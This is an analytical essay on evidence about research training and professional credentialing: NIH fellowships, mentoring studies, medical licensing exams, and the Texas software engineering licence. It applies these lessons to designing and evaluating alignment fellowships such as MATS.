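Suppose reviewers score applications from 0 to 100 and fund everyone who scores at least 70. Over the next five years, unfunded applicants publish an average of 2 + 0.04 × score papers, and funded applicants publish an average of 3 + 0.04 × score. If the average score is 50 among unfunded applicants and 80 among funded ones, the two groups average 4.0 and 6.2 papers, a difference of 2.2. The grant adds only one of those papers, since at a score of 70 the formulas give 4.8 papers without it and 5.8 with it. The other 1.2 come from funding people who would have published more anyway.

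In practice, a cut-off doesn't fully determine who gets a grant, because some people below the line reapply and succeed, and some above it turn the money down. Suppose 90% of people just above the line eventually get a grant, compared with 30% of those just below it. Crossing the line then raises the chance of a grant by 60 percentage points. If people just above the line also publish 0.6 more papers on average, the estimated effect of each grant is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 extra paper.

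Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, used this method to test whether a postdoctoral fellowship makes a young scientist more productive. They studied every application for these fellowships from 1980 to 2000. A fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. An ordinary regression, which adjusts for measured differences between applicants, gave about the same estimate.

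Because the two methods agree, the result probably doesn't come from reviewers picking better scientists. Its main weakness is that it measures the effect of winning the grant rather than of being trained, since a rejected applicant could often take a similar post paid for from a supervisor's research budget. Regression discontinuity also estimates the effect only for applicants near the funding cutoff, and the effect on an outstanding applicant could be larger or smaller.

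*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* follows people who applied for the same NIH fellowships between 1996 and 2008. Holding a fellowship raised the chance of winning a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. It raised the chance of winning an R01, the grant that usually marks an independent research career, by 4.6 to 6.1 points. By those figures, the NIH gained one more independent researcher for every 16 to 22 fellowships it awarded.

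Other studies of grants are less encouraging. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (2014) found that Russian medical researchers who won grants increased their publications and citations no more than rejected applicants did. Pooling this result with similar studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect, but the paper attributes this to "maturation". Someone who already publishes a lot at 28 is often improving faster than a colleague who doesn't, so the gap would grow even without a grant. Comparing people close to a cut-off reduces this problem, because they are more likely to have been improving at similar rates.

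Narrowly missing a grant may not do lasting harm to scientists who stay in research. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) matched 475 researchers who had just missed an R01 with 453 who had just won one. Over the next ten years, those who had missed had a 16.4% chance of publishing a highly cited "hit" paper, compared with 14.0% for the winners. Some of the weaker applicants may have left research after rejection, which would make those who remained look better. The R01 also funds research rather than training, but the result is a reason not to assume that every rejected applicant is a loss to the field.

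### Students of future prizewinners

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) asked how much a scientist's later success depends on the mentor. They used academic family trees of nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who had published more than 1.1 million papers.

Ma and colleagues studied students whose mentors had not yet won a prize but later would. They matched these students with others whose mentors had similar records and reputations at the time but never won a prize. They did this because famous mentors attract strong students, which makes it hard to tell from a simple comparison how much the mentoring mattered. They reasoned that the future winners already had an unusual ability to do celebrated research and could pass it on before anyone had recognised it.

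Students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win a prize, enter the National Academy of Sciences or become "superstars". Uzzi told Chemistry World that a superstar had to win a prize, enter the Academy and be among the most cited quarter of their field. The most successful students worked on original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentor.

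These ratios compare rare outcomes. If one student in 500 would normally win a prize, quadrupling the chance still leaves more than 99% without one.

The main weakness is that students and mentors chose each other. A perceptive student may notice which of two equally well-known professors has better ideas, and the same perceptiveness could later help the student's career. An exceptional student may also do much of the work that wins the mentor a prize. Once the mentor has won, the student has a famous supporter, which could help the student win election to an academy that chooses its own members. Matching mentors on their earlier records addresses none of these problems.

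*Mentorship, memory, and honor* (2026) presents Ma and colleagues' study under a heading about "scientific proof" of mentorship's influence on careers. It adds that their models explain 34 to 44% of the variation in students' success. This does not show that mentoring caused any of that variation, and the article has no new data on whether it did.

### Eight hours of training for mentors

Mentoring is easier to test in an experiment, because a university can randomly choose which mentors to train. In *Training Mentors of Clinical and Translational Research Scholars*, Pfund, House and colleagues (2014) studied 283 pairs of mentors and trainees at 16 medical research centres. They randomly assigned 144 mentors to eight hours of training and the other 139 to a control group. The trained mentors discussed case studies on topics such as communicating clearly, agreeing on expectations, checking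 what a trainee understands and helping a trainee become independent.

Everyone rated the mentors' skills on a seven-point scale before the training and again about three months after it. At the second interview, they also re-rated how skilled the mentors had been at the start. People's standards can change while they learn, which makes earlier and later ratings hard to compare. ARENA's surveys have the same difficulty.

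| Average change in rating | Trained mentors | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors rating themselves, before and after | +0.40 | +0.18 |
| Mentors rating themselves, looking back | +0.70 | +0.20 |
| Trainees rating their mentor, looking back | +0.35 | +0.16 |

The table leaves out the most informative comparison, trainees' before-and-after ratings of their mentors, which showed no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.20). The paper's abstract also omits this result, although it reports the favourable result from trainees' retrospective ratings.

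The trainees' answers deserve more weight than the mentors', because 93% of trainees didn't know whether their mentor had been trained. When interviewers asked what had changed, 44% of trainees with trained mentors described at least two improvements, compared with 24% in the control group. The figures for at least one improvement were 68% and 57%, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. Among the mentors themselves, 87% of those trained said they had changed something they did, compared with 42% of the others. This gap is much larger than the one in the trainees' answers, probably because people who have just spent eight hours on a course expect to have improved.

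The training therefore seems to have changed some mentors' behaviour a little. Pfund and colleagues did not follow the trainees long enough to learn whether they published more or stayed in research. The mentors were also volunteers. Of the 1,261 people the researchers contacted, 567 never replied and 179 declined, and some of those may have needed the training most.

Later trials have mostly tried other formats. *A randomized controlled pilot study of the University of Minnesota mentoring excellence* (2019) reached a favourable conclusion about online training, alone or followed by an in-person session. Online training would be cheaper for programmes whose mentors live in different cities, but this finding doesn't show whether training affects scientists' careers.

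### Five ways training could help

A research programme might teach someone skills, lead them to a better problem, introduce them to useful people, add prestige to their CV, or simply pay them to keep doing research. Organisers need to know which of these matters, because if the benefit is mostly money, they could give people grants without paying for a building.

Money and training time probably don't explain much of the benefit doctors got from training at the NIH. Many rejected applicants trained in research elsewhere, and attendees spent only about six months longer in training overall. When Azoulay and colleagues removed the 218 people in the comparison group least likely to have had serious research training, the estimated benefit of attending did not shrink. So the study mostly compares training at the NIH with training elsewhere, and something about the NIH made a difference.

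More training isn't always better, either. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (2023) reviews the few studies of postdoctoral work and later careers. One found that longer postdoctoral posts didn't lead to better academic jobs. Another found that biomedical scientists who did a postdoc earned less over their lifetimes than those who skipped it.

The best evidence that doctors gained skills at the NIH is the kind of research they went on to do. The campus was known for moving ideas between the laboratory and the hospital ward. After weighting, attendees published about 120% more basic science papers than rejected applicants and 54% more papers that linked laboratory work to a disease. They published 12% more ordinary clinical papers, a difference that could be due to chance. Prestige alone should have helped with papers of every kind, and it is hard to see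 how interviewers could have selected for talent in one style of research when most applicants had never published.

Azoulay and colleagues offer another argument against prestige as the explanation. Doctors who stayed for three years later published 106% more than the rejected applicants, and those who stayed for two published 49% more, even though a third year adds little to a CV. This argument is weaker than the one from research style, because supervisors knew by the end of the second year whom they wanted to keep, and the 106% could largely reflect their choice.

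The data are less informative about contacts. Former trainees who left the NIH didn't rely more than others on co-authored papers, which suggests that continued collaboration isn't the main explanation. But contacts can also help someone find a job or learn what other groups are working on, and publication records don't show these benefits.

Choosing one's own problem may matter more. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who worked at the NIH in the programme's early years, thought it important that trainees choose problems themselves rather than be "servants" in a supervisor's research. After leaving, attendees were more likely than non-attendees to publish papers with greater impact than their best work as trainees, even though their trainee work had set a higher standard. Ma and colleagues' finding about original topics is consistent with this. Neither study can rule out that the most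 able people were also the most independent.

Uzzi thinks mentors mainly pass on knowledge that nobody has written down. He told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that people learn this best face to face, and worried that remote work would harm young scientists' careers. Ma and colleagues didn't measure how mentors and students communicated, so his explanation is a guess. A fellowship with both remote and in-person places could test it by assigning some of those places at random.

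### What could carry over to a twelve-week fellowship

The NIH programme shows that people with little research experience can become productive scientists if they spend time in a good research environment early in their careers. It worked at least as well for applicants who hadn't yet published anything. Among them, attending led to 68% more papers for graduates of most medical schools and 170% more for graduates of the top ten.

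This finding could apply to alignment, but it conflicts with how fellowships tend to choose applicants. The NIH gained so many researchers partly because the draft brought in people who would otherwise have gone into ordinary medical practice. Alignment fellowships tend to prefer applicants who already do research and care about AI safety, many of whom would have entered the field anyway. Admitting a strong software engineer or biologist who is still undecided might help the field more, even if it is riskier for the mentor.

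It is much less certain that twelve weeks are enough. Two years at the NIH is about nine times as long. Only 12 of the 1,929 NIH trainees stayed for a year or less, and their later careers looked much like those of the rejected applicants. That is too few people to draw conclusions from, but they are the only ones in the study who trained for about as long as a MATS fellow who gets an extension. Fellowship organizers should therefore not use the 64% increase in papers to estimate the effect of their own programs.

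The increase also built up over careers that lasted 38 years on average. Alignment researchers can't wait that long to find out whether a programme works. The NIH's trainees kept its style of research for decades, which helped them because laboratory biology became more important to medicine over the same period. A fellow who forms equally lasting habits around one interpretability technique could be worse off when researchers abandon it.

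The advice to work on original topics applies mostly after a fellowship. Twelve weeks leave little time to recover from choosing a bad question, so starting with a mentor's idea is reasonable. Ma and colleagues studied whole careers and found that students who kept writing papers with their mentor tended to do less well. An extension would be a good time for a fellow to begin choosing their own questions.

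Prestige is probably the benefit that carries over most easily to short alignment fellowships, because a fellow can list a twelve-week program on a CV as soon as it ends. Some MATS alumni name prestige as a benefit. None of the biomedical studies shows that prestige alone makes anyone a better scientist.

The methods of these studies apply to alignment training better than their numerical results do. *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention* shows that a small programme can copy the NIH comparison. It compares 205 alumni of a fellowship that takes 10 to 15 people a year with everyone the fellowship interviewed but didn't select. MATS is much larger and has its mentors' rankings of the finalists, whereas Azoulay and colleagues had no notes from the NIH interviews.

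Regression discontinuity would work poorly at MATS's central cut-off, because most applicants who pass it still don't get a place. If applicants just above the cut-off had a 10% chance of becoming fellows, for example, the analyst would have to divide any jump in outcomes by 0.1 to estimate the fellowship's effect, which would multiply the uncertainty by ten.

The mentors' rankings allow a better comparison. If a mentor ranked five people and took two, the second and third were probably similar. MATS could collect one such pair from each mentor, leave out anyone who got a place with another mentor, and look up two years later who was working in the field. With 200 pairs, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference such as 80% of one group working in the field against 68% of the other. A programme with 100 mentors that runs three times a year could collect that many pairs in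 about a year.

Mentor training would be the easiest idea to borrow, since it takes eight hours and any effect on behaviour should appear within a fellowship. It can't help mentors who have no time, but it might do more for inexperienced ones. The mentors in Pfund and colleagues' trial had been mentoring for 15 years on average, and few people in alignment have that much experience.

Lewis, Martina and colleagues randomly assigned 150 pairs of mentors and early-career scholars from underrepresented groups to mentor training, peer mentoring among the scholars, both or neither. A fellowship could use the same design to test whether combining the two helps fellows more than either one alone, or whether one can replace the other.

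## How medicine licenses doctors

Practising medicine without a licence is a crime, but biomedical researchers need one only if their work involves treating patients. American doctors usually train for at least seven years after college, and several bodies judge them along the way. Researchers have compared some of these judgements with what later happened to the doctors' patients.

Suppose a student wants to treat adults in a Pennsylvania hospital. She faces these judgements:

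| Stage | Who judges | Main evidence | What failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical school, four years | Her teachers; a national committee accredits the school | Exams and reports from hospital placements | She repeats the work or leaves without a degree |
| Three licensing exams | Committees of doctors, teachers and members of the public set the pass mark | Computer-based tests | She can retake an exam, but needs all three for a licence |
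| Residency, three years | Senior doctors in her programme | Her work with patients | Closer supervision, extra training or dismissal |
| Licence | The state medical board | Degree, exam results, supervised training and conduct | She can't practise independently |
| Specialist certification | The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) | A completed residency and an exam | She can still practise, but many hospitals won't hire her |

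### School and exams

The committee that accredits medical schools reads each school's records and sends a team to visit. A student at an unaccredited American school would have no ordinary route to a licence. The American Medical Association (AMA) and the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) sponsor the committee. *AMA, AAMC up in arms over new accreditation rule* (Brady, 2026) reports that the US Department of Education has finalised a rule to separate accreditors from professional societies, and that groups representing medical schools and doctors are preparing to fight it in court.

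The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three parts, called Steps. Students usually take Step 1 after learning the basic science and Step 2, on clinical knowledge, before they apply for a residency. They take Step 3 during the residency. According to USMLE's *Performance Data*, the latest first-attempt pass rates for students and graduates of American MD-granting schools were 93% for Step 1, 98% for Step 2 and 96% for Step 3. The rates for those from foreign schools were 75%, 90% and 88%. Medical schools do most of the selecting before their students and graduates take the exams.

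If our student failed Step 1 the first time, she would probably pass eventually, since 71% of repeat attempts by American MD students succeeded in 2025. But AMA's *Some specialties matched only residents who passed license exams on first try* describes specialties that would then be closed to her.

### Residency

A resident is a qualified doctor who treats patients under supervision while learning a specialty. Since 2013, accredited residency programmes have rated their residents on Milestones, written descriptions of what a doctor can do at each level. The Milestones cover medical knowledge, patient care, communication, professionalism, learning from one's own practice, and working within the health system. On the usual scale, 1 means novice, 4 means ready for unsupervised practice, and 5 is a level that residents aspire to (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025, *Trainee-Physician Milestones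 Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*). Programmes report the ratings twice a year. A committee of senior doctors reviews the evidence on each resident, and the programme director makes the final decision.

Level 4 is a recommended goal for graduation, but residents do a good deal without a supervisor in the room long before then. A senior doctor watches at first, then stays within reach while the resident acts alone, and later only reviews what she did. Permission to act alone applies to particular tasks, so in her second year our doctor might admit a patient with pneumonia by herself at night but still need someone beside her to put a tube into a large vein. *Pass/Fail Grading and United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) Step 1 Reform* (Khorsand Askari, Wunderly and Shabpiray, 2026) cites a review which found that decisions to give this permission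 depend on the supervisor, the task and the setting as well as on the trainee. A cautious supervisor on a busy ward may therefore hold back a resident whom another would trust.

Supervision seems to protect patients while residents learn. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* covers 97 studies and concludes that patients mostly do about as well with residents as with senior doctors, provided the residents have dedicated supervision.

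### Exam scores and patient deaths

*The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini et al., 2014) compared the Step 2 scores of doctors who had graduated abroad and were practising in the United States with hospital records from about a decade later. Patients were more likely to die if their doctor had scored poorly.

The comparison has an obvious weakness, because doctors with high scores may get jobs in better hospitals or treat less seriously ill patients. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* criticises Norcini and colleagues for implying, without discussing causation directly, that the exam measures something that causes better care. Norcini and colleagues had pointed out that nobody can assign patients to doctors at random for this purpose.

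Norcini later led a study that included American graduates and covered 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed those data with a method that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. It covered 150,907 patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease, treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals. After adjusting for the patients' age, illness and other measured differences, it found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital (margin of error 1% to 11%).

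About 2.7% of the patients died, so 6% lower odds would mean roughly 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. That matters across a country, but it would be very little help to one patient choosing a doctor. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the risk of death, and differences between hospitals for 12%. The study also came from within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-sponsors the exam.

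Another result illustrates selection. People from foreign schools fail the exams more often, yet patients of the foreign graduates in this study had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates. The most likely explanation is that foreign graduates have to be unusually good to get an American residency. An employer who judged them by the pass rate of everyone from foreign schools who took the exam would wrongly expect their patients to do worse.

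### Certification exams and supervisors' ratings

Specialist certification adds another exam after residency. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. It compares doctors within the same hospital, which greatly reduces the risk of mistaking a hospital's quality for a doctor's skill.

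Hospital patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. Since 3.5% of patients died within seven days, the difference is about three deaths per 1,000 stays. At 30 days, patients of the top-scoring doctors were only 3.5% less likely to die, perhaps because a hospital doctor has less influence once a patient goes home.

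Milestone ratings, which supervisors gave after watching these doctors for years, predicted patient survival much less well than a written exam did. Patients of highly rated doctors died slightly more often than patients of doctors with low ratings, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from 5% fewer deaths to 11% more, so the ratings might have some value that the study missed.

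Supervisors' ratings of how well residents communicate predict how patients later score them. Chen, Mylod and colleagues linked the ratings to 87,885 patient surveys from 1,349 doctors' first year of unsupervised practice. Among doctors with higher communication ratings, 83.2% of patients gave the best possible overall score, compared with 79.7% for the other doctors. Supervisors hear residents talk to patients, so they can judge a skill that no multiple-choice test covers. The sample was a small and unusual part of the 51,147 graduates with ratings, though, because most graduates worked at places that didn't use the survey.

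Part of the difficulty is that supervisors rarely give low marks. In the survey study, 86% of the doctors had averaged at least 3.5 for communication six months before finishing. The programmes may also have applied different standards, so a 3.5 in one hospital might have been a 4 in another. Mentors' ratings at MATS have both problems.

Exam scores mainly predict other exam scores. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* describes a study of doctors training in blood diseases and cancer. Their licensing exam scores predicted their scores on later tests, but not how many awards, research abstracts or publications they had during the fellowship. This is one study in one specialty, but research output is closer than any other outcome in this literature to what an alignment programme wants to predict.

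### Where obstetricians trained

A different approach judges residency programmes by how their graduates' patients fare. *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) summarises a study by Asch and his colleagues of 4.9 million births in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007. The 4,124 obstetricians had trained in 107 programmes. The researchers counted tears, heavy bleeding, infections and other serious complications for the mother, and sorted the programmes into fifths.

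After adjustment, the complication rate was 10.3% for graduates of the top fifth and 13.6% for graduates of the bottom fifth, a difference of one complication in every 30 births. The adjustments covered the mothers' health and insurance, the doctors' sex and experience, and whether the hospital trained obstetricians. Other differences between hospitals, such as the number of nurses on a night shift, could still contribute to the gap.

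Luck may also explain part of the gap. Asch and his colleagues ranked programmes by complication rates and then compared them on those same rates, so a programme whose graduates had a run of bad luck would have landed in the bottom fifth. Ranking the programmes on half of their graduates and comparing the other half would have removed this effect. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because programmes that did well on one kind of complication also did well on others.

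Asch and his colleagues tested whether better programmes simply attract better trainees by adding licensing scores, which they had for 74% of the doctors, to their analysis. The rankings hardly changed. Asch concludes that either the exams miss clinical ability or residency teaches more of what matters. A third possibility is that strong programmes pick people for qualities the exams don't measure, such as steady hands. Asch adds that a patient has no reason to care whether her doctor was good from the start or became good in training. The difference does matter to a funder of alignment fellowships, which is paying for the improvement.

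### Paying to stay certified

Certificates from the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) once lasted for life. When the board first offered voluntary recertification, fewer than 10% of eligible doctors recertified, and the board later made it compulsory for doctors certified from 1990 onwards. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (Rottman, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) describes how all 24 of the main specialty boards are now replacing a big test every six to ten years with smaller, more frequent ones.

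Doctors have complained about the burden of maintaining certification. After ABIM raised its fees and requirements in 2014, petitions against the changes gathered more than 22,000 signatures. Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi modelled the programme's cost in *A Cost Analysis of the American Board of Internal Medicine's Maintenance-of-Certification Program*. Their estimate was $5.7 billion over ten years for more than 250,000 doctors (UCSF, 2015), or about $23,000 each. Most of that is the value of the doctors' time rather than fees.

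The benefits of recertification are much less clear. Peri and Eisenberg (2025) cite an analysis of 33 studies in *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*. Sixteen of the studies linked recertification to better results, 14 found no link and three linked it to worse results. Peri and Eisenberg also know of no solid evidence that doctors with the old lifetime certificates provide worse care. A study in hospitals for military veterans found no difference between these doctors and those who had to recertify.

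ABIM (2025) reports a study of more than 4,000 hospital doctors who took its new assessment, an open-book test of up to 30 questions every three months. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. The study used patients from the two years before the doctors started the assessment, so it is good evidence that the questions identify better doctors but no evidence that answering them improves anyone. The lead researcher also works for ABIM.

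The 1990 rule allows a fairer test of recertification. Doctors certified in 1989 and 1991 should be much alike, except that only the 1991 group has to recertify. Comparing their patients' outcomes many years later would be similar to the studies of NIH applicants just above and below a funding line. Unless such a comparison favours the 1991 group, the critics have the better case on recertification, though the first certification exam looks worthwhile.

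### A pass mark used to rank people

The licensing exams are meant to show state boards whether someone knows enough to practise. A 2019 conference report from the USMLE programme explains that the exams' designers aimed to make scores most precise at the pass mark. A test designed this way can be poor at distinguishing strong candidates from one another.

An extreme example shows why. Suppose two borderline candidates take a 100-question test, and one has a 40% chance of getting each question right while the other has a 60% chance. The better candidate will almost always score higher. Two excellent candidates, with chances of 97% and 99%, will average three mistakes and one mistake, and the better one will tie or do worse about 22% of the time. The real exam is harder than this for strong students, but a difference of a few points between two high scores still meant less than many people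 assumed.

Residency directors used the scores anyway, for understandable reasons. In 2019, 38,376 people competed for 32,194 first-year places, and the average applicant by then applied to about 90 programmes. Many medical schools had stopped giving detailed grades, and a Step 1 score was one of the few numbers that meant the same thing for every applicant. Students responded by studying for the exam at the expense of their courses, and some described a "parallel curriculum".

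In February 2020 the USMLE programme announced that it would replace numeric Step 1 scores with pass/fail results. Its *Step 1 pass/fail score reporting implementation date* (2021) set the change for 26 January 2022. Steps 2 and 3 kept numeric scores. First-time pass rates among MD students fell from 98% in 2020 to 91% in 2024. The decline began in 2021, before the change took effect, so pass/fail reporting can't be the whole explanation. Still, people who need only a pass have less reason to keep studying once they expect to pass.

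Much of the pressure moved to the next exam, Step 2. Khorsand Askari and colleagues found that directors expected to rely more on Step 2 scores and on grades from hospital placements, which vary widely between schools and assessors. *Predicting Step 2 CK Performance Using Automated Feature Selection and Nested Cross-Validation* reports that 96% of directors considered Step 2 scores when offering interviews in 2022. That was only two points higher than a year earlier for American graduates and six points higher for foreign ones, because nearly all directors already used the scores.

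If a basic alignment exam produced a score, selectors would probably use it to sort applicants, whatever its designers intended. This would probably happen faster than it did in medicine because selectors would have more applications to read for each place. Residencies had about 1.2 applicants for every place, while MATS had about 18 for every offer in summer 2026. Reporting only a pass would prevent sorting by score, but selectors would then need another way to sort the applications.

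### Why it works for doctors

Medical licensing depends on doctors agreeing about a large body of knowledge. An examiner can write a question about treating a heart attack and expect specialists at other hospitals to choose the same answer. Alignment has a small core of agreed knowledge, including how a transformer works, how to design a control and how to judge whether a difference is due to chance. Beyond that, Wentworth and Nanda would set different exams. A test of the core is feasible, but passing it would be weak evidence that someone can choose a good research question.

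Doctors also see many similar cases. A new obstetrician delivers about 120 babies a year. At the complication rates Asch reports, a graduate of a top programme should have about 12 complications a year and a graduate of a bottom one about 16. Chance moves either number by three or four, so one year is too short to tell the two apart reliably. After ten years the expected totals are about 124 and 163, and chance moves them by only 11 or so, so the difference is clear. An alignment researcher who finishes two papers a year has 20 after ten years, each on a different question.

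Deaths and complications are also easy to count, and most of those in these studies happened within days. Papers and citations can be counted, but they may not measure whether a model became safer, and even safety benchmarks can give conflicting results, as in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment. For some alignment tasks, however, an examiner can know the answers in advance. A programme could give every trainee the same ten models, five of them with planted flaws, and count the correct verdicts. This would measure how well trainees audit models, but not whether they can invent a better audit.

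Finally, patients can't judge doctors for themselves, because they lack the expertise and, in an emergency, the time. The people who hire alignment researchers are mostly other researchers, who can read a candidate's code and ask about it. The public is in the patient's position only when it relies on a safety assessment, such as when a company releases a model because its evaluators found no serious danger. So there is a better argument for licensing the people who sign these assessments than for licensing everyone who studies alignment. Medicine already makes roughly this distinction by requiring a medical licence to prescribe a drug but not to discover one.

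### Supervision without a licence

A fellowship could still increase fellows' responsibility in stages, as medicine does with trainee doctors, because this doesn't depend on a law or a national exam. The mentor and fellow would first list tasks such as running a training job, choosing controls, deciding that an evaluation is ready to report, and handling a model with a hidden motive. For each task, the mentor would record whether the fellow needs someone watching, needs a check before anyone relies on the result, or can work alone with occasional reviews. A fellow might be trusted to code alone within a fortnight and still need a second opinion on statistics at the end of the programme.

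An employer would learn more from such a record than from a rating of 8 out of 10. The record would be useful even if it predicted nothing, because the checks would catch mistakes while the fellow was learning. But Milestones predicted patient deaths poorly, so nobody should treat the record as a certificate until someone has tested it. MATS could have a research manager judge the same tasks as the mentor, without seeing the mentor's answers. It could then check whether fellows who were allowed to work alone found more of the errors planted in a later exercise.

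Time is the main obstacle. Residents work alongside senior doctors for years, whereas a MATS mentor guarantees about an hour a week for twelve weeks. The mentor could therefore watch only a few tasks, and should probably pick those where a mistake would be hardest to notice later, such as designing a control or choosing a benchmark.

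## The software engineering licence and today's AI safety certificates

Software engineering is a closer parallel to alignment than medicine is. When American engineers tried to license it, its methods were new and disputed, and most software engineers had employers who could judge their work. The attempt began in Texas in 1998 and ended in April 2019, when a national exam that very few people had taken was given for the last time.

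### The Texas licence

American states license professional engineers, who may sell engineering services to the public and approve designs for structures such as bridges. In June 1998, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a separate discipline. Speed (1999), a former director of the board, explained the rules in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* No software exam existed yet, so the board relied on experience. Applicants needed a suitable degree, nine references and 16 years of engineering work, or 12 years if their degree came from an accredited engineering programme.

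The law required anyone who wrote software to control machinery or power systems to have a licence or an exemption. People who worked only on their full-time employer's own products or premises were exempt, as long as they didn't call themselves engineers outside the company. An employee could therefore write the code for a pacemaker without a licence, while an independent consultant who offered to engineer the same code needed one.

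Texas licensed a little over 60 software engineers based on their experience, according to Wittliff (2012), in *Finally, a PE Path for Software Engineers*. After four years, two Rice University professors reviewed the effects of licensing in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM. They had been sceptical from the start, and they concluded that licensing had had practically no effect, good or bad. No student had asked them about it. The main change at Rice was renaming their software engineering course "software construction" to avoid conflict with the law.

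### Why the computer scientists withdrew

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading society for computer scientists, had been working with the IEEE Computer Society since 1993 to make software engineering a profession. Their joint projects included a code of ethics, a curriculum and a catalogue of what software engineers should know. When Texas asked the two societies to help design a licensing exam, ACM set up a panel to advise its governing council.

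The Texas board's representatives told the panel that they wanted to license software engineers to assure public safety. Communications of the ACM's *Not Now, Not Like This* explains why this didn't persuade the panel. Nobody knew how to write a test that would show that a person's programs were safe, and programs had nothing like a building code. A minority of the panel still wanted to help because they thought states would license software engineers anyway. The majority feared that ACM's name would make people believe the safety problem was solved. Several council members also suspected engineering bodies of wanting the fees.

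In May 1999, the council declared licensing premature and stopped helping with the Texas exam. In June 2000, it left the committee it ran with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too focused on licensing. Communications of the ACM published two main reasons for opposing licensing. A software engineer could get a licence only as a professional engineer, and so had to pass tests on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The public would also take the licence as a guarantee of reliable software, and the field didn't know how to guarantee that.

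In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Communications of the ACM), John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired an ACM task force on safety-critical software, gave more practical objections. The engineering examiners had switched entirely to multiple-choice questions after candidates went to court over subjective marking, and the task force doubted that such questions could test the skills that matter for safety. Examiners usually took three years to update an exam, which was too slow for computing. Nearly everyone who wrote safety-critical software would be exempt from licensing anyway. Knight and Leveson thought that voluntary certification had most of the same faults and could succeed only if most practitioners and employers accepted it.

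### The national exam

Supporters of licensing continued without ACM. Wittliff, then president of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), argued that planes, power grids, medical equipment and nuclear reactors depended on software whose failure could harm the public. One supporter wrote in Communications of the ACM that licensing had a good record of helping disciplines mature. NCEES, the council that sets American engineering exams, cited a survey in which two-thirds of software engineers in industry supported a licensing exam.

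Thornton (2012), in *Professional Licensure for Software Engineers*, compared the licence to a driving licence. It would show that someone had met a minimum standard, without ranking those above it, and would apply only where software could endanger people. Someone writing a crossword app wouldn't need one, but someone writing a nuclear plant's control software might. This answers some of ACM's fears that a licence would seem to promise reliable software, though the public may read more into a licence than Thornton did.

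Ten state boards asked for a software engineering licensing exam, and its designers prepared it carefully. *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, 2012) describes how they emailed a survey to 4,386 working addresses and got 323 complete replies. Respondents rated how important each activity and topic was for protecting the public, and 44 of the 48 knowledge topics scored high enough to pass. The resulting exam had 80 questions, with the most weight (17.5%) on working out what software needs to do and 15% on safety, security and privacy. The designers expected every state to adopt the licence eventually.

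The first sitting was in April 2013. Over the first five annual sittings, NCEES counted 81 candidates in total, about 16 a year. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) compares the number of people taking each of the once-a-year engineering exams for the first time in April 2017:

| Exam | First-time candidates |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 317 |
| Architectural | 90 |
| Industrial and systems | 65 |
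| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
| Software | 15 |

NCEES reviews any exam that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. After such a review, its directors voted in February 2018 to end the software engineering exam in 2019.

### Disputed knowledge or no reason to take it

Most of the evidence suggests that the exam failed because no law or employer made software engineers take it, rather than because they disagreed about what a competent colleague should know. An NCEES official told NSPE that it was hard to get people to take an exam if state boards weren't regulating the work. Wittliff and his allies had made a requirement less likely by promising to keep the exemptions for people who worked in industry.

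The experience route in Texas required no software exam, so arguments about the right answers couldn't have deterred anyone. It still attracted few people, although the requirement of 12 to 16 years of experience kept many out. By 1999, Britain had also offered software engineers chartered status for almost a decade, based on education, experience and an interview with experts. In a sidebar to Speed's article, the consultant Trevor Burridge wrote that only a small minority of British developers applied. Employers didn't ask for chartered engineers because there were so few, and developers didn't apply because employers didn't ask. This is one consultant's impression, but a voluntary alignment exam could easily attract few candidates for the same reason.

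The lack of a legal requirement isn't the whole explanation, because most states also exempted chemical engineers who worked in industry, and 317 of them still took their exam. Software engineers had an extra obstacle, separate from any dispute over what they should know. Before the software exam, they normally had to pass an eight-hour general engineering exam that included irrelevant subjects such as chemistry and thermodynamics. Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, acknowledged that many competent software engineers had backgrounds that didn't prepare them for it.

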